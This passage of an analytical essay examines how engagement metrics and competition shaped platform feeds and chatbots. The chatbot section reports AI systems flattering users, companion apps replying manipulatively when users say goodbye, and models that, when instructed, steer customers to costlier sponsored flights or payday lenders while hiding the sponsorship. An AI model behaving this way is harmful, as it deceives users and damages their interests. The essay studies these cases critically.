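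Narrower changes seem to reduce engagement less. In the experiment without reshared posts, participants who kept their usual feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced time on Facebook by only about 5%, and people did not noticeably move to other platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

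A platform could also ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can make people more likely to keep using a platform. If so, a company could improve its feed without losing users to a rival. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, and most rankings still depend mainly on engagement.

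Milli and colleagues built an example of such a feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

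A small change largely solved this problem. When a participant rated several tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers assembled both feeds afterwards from the survey answers, and nobody scrolled through them, so their effect on how long people stay is unknown.

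## Company records: what platforms did when use fell or a rival was winning

The most direct evidence of why companies changed their ranking rules is their own emails, memos, test results and sworn testimony. These records show the order of events and often the reasons people gave at the time. But most became public because an insider leaked them or a lawyer wanted a jury to see them, so they contain more damaging remarks and less routine safety work than a representative sample would.

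### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendation system in early 2011, the system was designed to get as many clicks as possible. Business Insider gives the example of a viewer looking for footage of a recent fight, who might click on a video with a picture of a punch and a title about a knockout, then find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The disappointed viewer would try another video, and YouTube counted every click as a success.

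On March 15, 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but the site had as many visitors as before, and they watched for longer. Most videos with misleading titles and pictures started to disappear, according to Businessworld. One creator who had quit a job to make such videos called Goodrow to complain that they could no longer pay their mortgage.

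When YouTube explained the change to creators, it mocked cleavage in thumbnails but also gave commercial reasons. It said that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and that longer viewing would bring in more revenue. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work, because it was rewarding longer visits to the whole site.

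An invented example shows what the new metric could and could not fix. Suppose YouTube offers each of these videos to 100 people:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man talking about a fight, with a title that promises footage | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Footage of the fight | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| A gripping but false theory that the fight was staged | 10 | 15 | 150 |

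Ranking by clicks puts the misleading title first. Ranking by watch time puts it last, but places the false theory above the real footage. By 2019, critics inside and outside YouTube were complaining that ranking by watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and the company was developing a measure of "quality watch time" (Fortune, 2019). The 2012 change clearly reduced clickbait. It is harder to say whether viewers were better off overall, because YouTube treated longer viewing as both the goal and the evidence that people were happier.

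YouTube competed with television for people's evenings, but it would probably have made this change without any rivals, because longer visits let it show more ads. Facebook became a serious competitor in video only later. It publicised its 4 billion daily views, counting any video a user saw for at least three seconds. Goodrow was frustrated that journalists compared the two companies by views, but YouTube did not go back to maximising this cruder metric.

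### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in use. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote in a memo that the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why" it had happened.

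Facebook responded by scoring the interactions that a post set off and ranking the feed to produce more of them. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Interactions counted for more or less depending on whether they involved friends, group members or strangers.

A post earned points for comments and shares whether or not people were enjoying themselves. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of BuzzFeed's own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, these would have been worth as much as 870,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content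 or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the complaint, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

In its own tests in August 2018, Facebook found that people were spending less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. This is unusually direct evidence that a metric can diverge from users' welfare, because the company measured both after the same change.

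### What political parties told Facebook

The ranking also changed what people posted. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

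These accounts closely match the selection argument. No one at Facebook asked Polish politicians to be more negative, and some of the parties that became more negative worried about the effect on democracy. But the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame the algorithm. An outside measurement from Spain is also inconclusive. The security company Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before Facebook announced the new ranking.

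### The angry emoji

From 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that an employee warned the weights could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that people may also react angrily, with good reason, to a video of police abuse.

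The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. "Love" did add far more points in total, but the total doesn't show which posts gained. A post with 100 angry reactions earned as many points as one with 500 likes, however often people clicked "love" on other posts. Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero, though that change alone would not have stopped a furious comment from earning 30 points.

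### How long the repairs took

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting how far reshared posts spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Facebook's content-quality team later focused on a part of the ranking formula that boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Reducing this boost for posts about politics and health cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

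The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook had justified this metric as a way to improve well-being, and its managers were now using it to decide whether to launch a fix.

In August 2021, nearly three years after Peretti's email, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will exploit any ranking system, which is why Facebook had a team to deal with this. Responding to the broader criticism, company spokesman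 Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Only part of this case is drift. Facebook's managers deliberately chose the weights, so the first harm came from a badly designed objective. The gradual change in what publishers and parties posted fits the definition of drift better. Keeping the weights after researchers had reported the problem was also a deliberate choice.

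The published memos attribute the ranking change to falling use, without naming a rival that caused the fall. A monopolist would also lose money if people went outside or watched television instead. In 2018, Facebook may have been close to a monopoly in sharing with friends. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, claimed that it had been one since 2011. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the FTC's case in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), but it ruled only on whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the decision. It accepted that apps for sharing with friends might still have been a separate market in 2020. If so, Facebook adopted the ranking, and resisted some of the repairs, while it faced fairly weak competition.

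### Meta copies TikTok

That changed with TikTok, which came to the United States in 2018. It filled its feed with short videos, mostly from strangers, that its software predicted each user would like. According to the District Court, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok grew. By 2021, Meta, Facebook's owner, estimated that TikTok was reducing the time Facebook's active users spent there by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had installed TikTok.

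Meta copied the format by adding short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It measured their effect by withholding them from some users, and people who had Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram. But Meta showed fewer ads alongside Reels, and the move reduced its revenue in the short term. Even with 48% more viewing, a company loses revenue if its average revenue per minute falls by more than about a third. A company without a rival would have had less reason to accept such a loss, so competition probably made Meta adopt the format faster and more widely. Competition also gave users fewer ads alongside Reels, which they slightly preferred.

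The new format reversed the company's aim in 2018, when Zuckerberg described passive video as worse for people than contact with friends. By January 2025, Americans spent most of their time on Facebook watching videos and only 17% of it viewing content from friends. On Instagram, they spent 7% of their time on friends' content. Besides TikTok, the court pointed to faster mobile networks, better recommendation software, and a growing preference for private messages over public posts as causes.

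The judge concluded that Meta was giving people what they wanted. In surveys, users asked for more posts from friends, but when Facebook showed them 20% more or 20% fewer, the time they spent barely changed. This result is good evidence about what holds people's attention but weaker evidence about their welfare, because the dispute is over whether time spent is a good measure of it. The court was deciding whether Meta had a monopoly, so it mainly needed to know which apps people used instead of Facebook and Instagram.

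### Borderline content and safety staff

The clearest claims that this race did harm come from former employees. In March 2026, Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC published interviews with more than a dozen insiders and whistleblowers for the documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. One, a former Meta engineer they call Tim, had been on a team that worked to reduce borderline content, the platforms' name for harmful but legal posts, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said a senior vice president decided to stop limiting such posts when users were engaging with them, because Meta was losing to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said.

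Another former senior employee said that Meta put 700 staff on expanding Reels while it refused safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten more people to work on elections. These figures compare additions to staff and don't include the people Meta already employed on safety. Brandon Silverman, whose company Facebook had bought, took part in some senior discussions and described Zuckerberg as "very paranoid" about competition.

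Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. One compared comments on Reels with comments on Instagram's main feed.

| Kind of comment | How much more common it was on Reels |
|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 75% |
| Hate speech | 19% |
| Violence and incitement | 7% |

These figures measure how common such comments were, not how much engagement they produced. They are also relative, so a 75% increase could mean a rise from 4 comments in 1,000 to 7, or from 4 in 100 to 7. Reels come from strangers, and people are probably politer to their friends, so a monopolist that launched the same product might have had the same problem. Competition could explain why Meta launched Reels before the safeguards were ready, as Motyl alleges. He also said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce protections, and that those teams had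 an incentive to refuse because toxic posts got more engagement.

Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and said that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". It pointed to its investment in safety and to new protections for teenagers.

Tim's account directly links a rival to a weaker safety rule, which few other published records do. But it is one anonymous engineer's recollection of what managers said, and he gave no figure for how much more borderline content people saw. Silverman's remarks and the staffing decisions make it more plausible that Meta put growth first, but they don't confirm the decision about borderline posts.

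India's 2020 ban on TikTok offers a possible test of whether competition from TikTok caused Meta to relax its limits. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while use had not changed in a weighted average of similar countries. If competition was the cause, people in India should have seen a smaller increase in borderline posts than people elsewhere, unless Meta applied the same rules everywhere. Meta could check this with its own data.

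TikTok was also under pressure, even though it was winning. Ruofan Ding, who helped build its recommendation software from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that TikTok changed the algorithm almost weekly to gain market share. He began to see more borderline posts, which appeared only after people had browsed for a while. He compared engineers like himself to the people who build a car's engine and rely on another team for the brakes. TikTok called the whistleblowers' allegations "fabricated claims" and said it invested in technology to stop people from ever seeing harmful content.

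### Filters, private accounts and growth targets

In February 2026, a jury in Los Angeles began hearing a young woman's claim that she had become addicted to Instagram as a child. Her lawyers produced internal emails about a decision from late 2019, before Reels existed. The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes them from the court transcript. The group campaigns against Meta, so it had reason to choose the passages most damaging to the company.

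Instagram had temporarily banned filters that altered people's faces in the way cosmetic surgery does. An executive, Jon Hegeman, objected that a ban on effects that makeup could not produce would "limit our ability to be competitive in Asian markets". A memo then set out two options:

- **Keep the ban:** this would reduce the risk to users' well-being but limit growth.
- **Lift the ban, but stop recommending the filters:** this would cost less growth but leave a "notable well-being risk".

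Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, chose the second option about two months after the ban began. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's public affairs, had warned that critics would "rightly" accuse it of putting growth over responsibility. Margaret Stewart, the employee who had asked for the ban, wrote that the outside experts she had consulted were nearly unanimous about the harm, but that hard proof might take many years. Zuckerberg defended the decision at the trial, saying that a ban would have gone too far in restricting what people could make and that Meta had never created such filters itself (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*).

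Hegeman's argument depends on rivals, because Instagram would have lost far fewer users by banning the filters if no other app had offered them. Other decisions in the records can be explained without competition. In 2019, Meta allegedly rejected a proposal to make all teenagers' accounts private by default after its growth team found that this would "likely smash engagement", according to a court filing reported by The Verge. A monopolist would also have had reason to avoid that loss. Meta later began putting teenagers on Instagram into private accounts, so the expected drop in engagement did not rule out the change permanently.

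The trial also examined how Meta sets its targets. Zuckerberg testified that he had long ago stopped giving teams goals for time spent, and that people use a product more if it is valuable to them. He added that time is one of the few measures a company can use to compare itself with competitors. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". The Daily Journal reported that the jury also saw "milestones" for daily Instagram use, which rose from 40 minutes per person for 2023 to 46 for 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these were goals.

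In August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wanted teenagers to have more "sessions", not to spend more time on the app, although time had also been rising (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Targeting sessions instead of time does not necessarily protect anyone. A teenager who opens the app twenty times a day for a minute each time has ten times as many sessions as one who opens it twice for ten minutes each, and may find it harder to concentrate at school.

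The lawsuit partly determines what Meta's witnesses emphasise. In the competition case, Meta benefited from showing that it was competing with TikTok for users' time, and Mosseri called Reels the most successful set of features he had seen tested in 17 years at the company because of the extra time people spent. In the addiction cases, Meta benefits from describing that time as a by-product. Test results that employees recorded before either lawsuit are therefore more reliable than later testimony about motives.

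### TikTok's withheld safety change

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023. According to the document, TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding people with harmful videos on one theme. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

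According to the document, the group on the old version included a 16-year-old whose feed filled with videos about suicide, self-harm and depression, and who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Almost 10% broke its rules. Another 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke none, so a moderator judging each video separately would have let them through. This does not establish whether the safer version would have saved him. TikTok said it was committed to user safety.

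State lawsuits had already revealed similar measurements. NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes internal material showing that some of TikTok's tools for limiting screen time would barely reduce it. The company released and promoted the tools anyway. TikTok said the states' complaint cherry-picked misleading material, and courts have sealed much of the evidence that could show whether that is true.

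A/B tests like this are routine, and even a platform without rivals would want to know how a safer feed affects its advertising revenue. This test was different because the people left out lacked a protection, apparently without knowing it. But TikTok gave the safer version to the other 90% before it knew how much use it would lose.

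## Chatbots tuned by user ratings, engagement and advertising

Feeds have to infer what people like from what they watch and click, but chatbot companies can also ask them. OpenAI's ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its answers, and in April 2025 the company used those ratings to help train a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was so sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

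### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

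The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several changes to a chatbot's training reward can together favor flattery even when no single change does. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the flattering answer gets the higher total only when ratings count for more than 40% of it. If ratings start at zero weight and three changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer stays ahead after any one or two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.735 to 0.71 after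 all three.

OpenAI then reviewed the new model in several ways:

- **Automated tests:** the results generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers:** some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
- **A/B test:** the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

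OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

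Later reporting suggests that usage mattered as well as ratings. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that people who tried the new version in tests were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. They also reported that employees had discussed the model's sycophancy before the release, whereas OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. If the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than it acknowledged.

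The episode illustrates most of the selection argument. OpenAI had several versions of a product, chose between them partly on the basis of users' reactions, and released the one it chose to everyone. The version users preferred was worse for some of them. No one at OpenAI seems to have wanted a model that flattered users, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged flattery.

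The argument also depends on companies correcting problems too late or too weakly, whereas OpenAI reversed this update within days. But the update's flattery was blatant, and milder flattery might have gone uncorrected.

OpenAI doesn't mention rivals in its own accounts, and a monopolist could have made the same mistake by training on the same ratings. The evidence that competition mattered comes from a later period. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The goals he shared included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that rivals affected OpenAI's targets, but not that the company made its models more flattering to meet them.

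### How flattering ordinary chatbots are

Milder flattery was already common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. According to their 2025 preprint, the GPT-4o version they used dated from November 2024, five months before the failed update.

The researchers measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material:

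| Material | Human advisers who endorsed the action | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | No human comparison | 47% |

The rates in the first and last rows are based only on answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such an answer to about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts. If it endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all the statements. The other answers ignored the act or helped without commenting on it. Including them in different ways did not change the overall finding that models endorse people's actions more than humans do.

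The human rate in the Reddit row is zero because the researchers picked only posts the community had condemned. Any disagreement with the community therefore counts as flattery, even a random mistake, so a model that answered by tossing a coin would score 50%. Testing the same models on posts the community had approved would show whether their mistakes favour the writer. The results for personal advice are better evidence of a bias, because human advisers endorsed some of those actions and rejected others.

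### Whether people prefer flattery

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half talked to a version told to treat those actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

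Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgment were larger. Making the reply sound warmer or more machine-like did not change those effects. Neither did telling participants that a human had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more than the supposed AI. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

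This is good evidence that a metric based on ratings can diverge from users' interests, but it exaggerates how much a company would gain from flattery. The live chats compared the flattering chatbot only with one that condemned people whatever they had done. A tactful, honest adviser might have earned ratings as high as the flatterer's. The researchers didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

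Participants also only said that they would return. The study did not track whether they did, or whether they lost faith in the chatbot when its advice turned out badly. OpenAI's A/B test is more realistic in this respect because it recorded what people did with an actual product. But it was also short, and people may take months to discover that they received bad advice about a marriage.

### Public leaderboards

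Companies also compete for votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Developers cite the ranking in their announcements, and customers use it to compare models.

A ranking adds competitive pressure that private ratings lack. Developers may have to keep making their chatbots' answers more pleasing just to keep their places in the ranking, like the two creators who kept adding bait to their videos.

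*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best result. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Private testing can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each one's rating by 10 points in either direction, the highest-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is. This misleads customers but does not change how the model behaves. The second is selecting variants that voters really do prefer, whether because their answers are better or only more attractive.

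Meta publicised the high leaderboard ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when voters later judged it. Tuning a separate model for the leaderboard exposes fewer customers to any flattery that model has learned, but it also makes the ranking a poor guide to the model they use.

None of this shows that flattery itself wins votes. Voters see two answers side by side, which may make empty praise easier to spot than in a private chat. Also, many of their questions are about code or facts, where agreeing with the user helps less.

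### Companion apps and goodbyes

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, 11.5% contained a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest across the three chatbots the researchers examined.

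The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified each reply to the farewell.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
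| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, 37% of farewells drew manipulative replies when Flourish is excluded, and 31% when it is included. The paper's abstract describes these as real farewells, but only the companions' replies came from live products. If real users of the other five apps said goodbye as rarely as Flourish users did, manipulative replies to a farewell would occur in about 4% of conversations. The most devoted users would receive them much more often.

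To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the team had built. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the live apps.

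| Reply to the farewell | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 | Share in live apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | – |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 16% |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 13% |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 34% |
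| Begging the user not to abandon it | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 21% |

Every tactic kept people talking longer. The hint worked by making them curious, and other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the people had said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, including one person who offered to talk again after eight that evening even though the companion had "grabbed" them.

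In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a close bond.

Selection would favour the hint, which produced about 16 times as many extra messages as a neutral goodbye and left people no more inclined to quit. A company that tested these replies and tracked both engagement and cancellations would have reason to keep the hint and drop the begging. Users who quit in disgust would therefore protect others from the crudest tactics, but not from the most effective one.

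The live apps do not fit this pattern. The hint made up only 16% of their manipulative replies, while begging made up 21%. If the companies had been selecting replies that drew extra messages, we would expect the hint to be more common than begging. The clinginess may instead come from the characters the chatbots play. On several of these apps, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A chatbot playing a jealous lover may object when a user leaves because jealous lovers in stories often do.

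De Freitas and colleagues interpret the zero for Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit. But it is a single wellness app, and it differs from the others in too many other ways to establish this. The audit also covered only one period, so it shows manipulation in live products but not that the products drifted towards it over time.

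### Who puts advertisements in chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot company a reason to care about what users buy as well as how long they stay. Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google later added them to AI-written answers in its search engine. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or its cheapest subscription.

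OpenAI also published rules for the ads. They would be labeled, appear below the answer, and not influence the answer. Advertisers would not see people's conversations. The company would not show ads to users under 18 or next to sensitive topics such as health and politics.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to maximise the time people spent with Claude. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less by refusing advertising than a company with hundreds of millions of non-paying users would.

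OpenAI's rule that ads must not affect answers prevents the most obvious harm, but advertising could still shape the chatbot indirectly. Longer conversations have room for more ads, so a product team that kept whichever version of the chatbot earned more advertising revenue could select for longer conversations, even if no advertiser influenced any answer. OpenAI said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which would prevent this as long as the company kept to it.

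### Chatbots with orders to promote a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models would respond if a company let a sponsor influence their answers. They gave the models instructions that a travel company might write, with some airlines named as sponsors. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one.

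Most models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so 83% of the time. Models also treated customers differently depending on how rich they seemed. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsor about 9 percentage points less often to poorer customers and 17 points more often to richer ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models were weighing the company's profit against the customer's money. They varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted this formula to each model's answers:

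probability of recommending the sponsor = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁) / w + γ × r × c₁)

- c₁ is the price of the sponsor's flight and c₀ the price of the other one.
- w is the customer's wealth, and r is the company's commission as a share of the price.
- α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor.
- β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's interest and to the company's.
- σ is a function that turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

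Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsor almost every time, so the commission could have little further effect. Still, the pattern suggests that these models were following an instruction to promote the sponsor rather than pursuing revenue. If so, a company could change the behaviour by changing the instruction, which would be much easier than undoing a habit learned from months of sales.

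When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, many promoted the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually promoted it more, often in over 90% of cases.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. In one condition, GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsor's more expensive flight 94% of the time. Mentioning a flight is milder than recommending it, and the researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when the models mentioned the sponsor's flight, they failed to say that it was sponsored in 65% of cases on average, and omitted its price in 21%.

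The worst results came when a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of cases. Each of the other nine models in this test did so in more than 60%.

These figures measure how models behaved when researchers supplied the sponsor, not what ChatGPT or Grok customers encounter. OpenAI's rules forbid this kind of arrangement. The figures also don't measure drift, because no one had selected or trained the models for advertising revenue.

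The large differences between models also matter because sites can choose which model to use. A shopping site that wanted to promote payday loans could choose almost any of these models except Claude. If sites chose models by how much sponsored business they brought in, the models that more readily promote products like payday loans would spread, even if no developer changed its model.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments on 12 models. Adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, to the user's message eliminated the preference for the sponsor in every model. It did not solve the problem of harmful products such as the loans. The request also protects only users who suspect they need it, and they have little reason to suspect this when a chatbot hides its sponsor.

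### A drug advertisement before the question

A model may favour an advertiser even without being told to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports the results of a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 cases written by doctors and asked which treatment they would choose. The models saw each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs.

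The ad raised the share of answers in which models chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The study analysed 258,559 answers, about 650 on average for each combination of model and case, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Most of the changes were from one medically appropriate treatment to another. The ads did not clearly lead models to recommend unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The researchers didn't measure whether patients paid more or fared worse. In a sample of longer answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad, but a larger share repeated its claims.

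Some of the effect may have little to do with persuasion. The study compared an advertisement with no advertisement, and any passage about a drug might make a model more likely to choose it. Testing a neutral paragraph with the same facts would help separate persuasion from the effect of mentioning the drug. The distinction hardly matters for a patient, because the company that pays gets its drug mentioned either way.

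This experiment is closer to a live product than the airline test, since the models had no orders to sell anything. But the researchers placed the ad where the model would read it before answering. Under OpenAI's rules, ads appear below the answer, do not influence it, and do not appear beside questions about health. The result is therefore a reason to keep ads out of what the model reads. This will be harder for AI agents that browse the web for users, because they come across other companies' ads on the pages they visit.

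### Whether users notice

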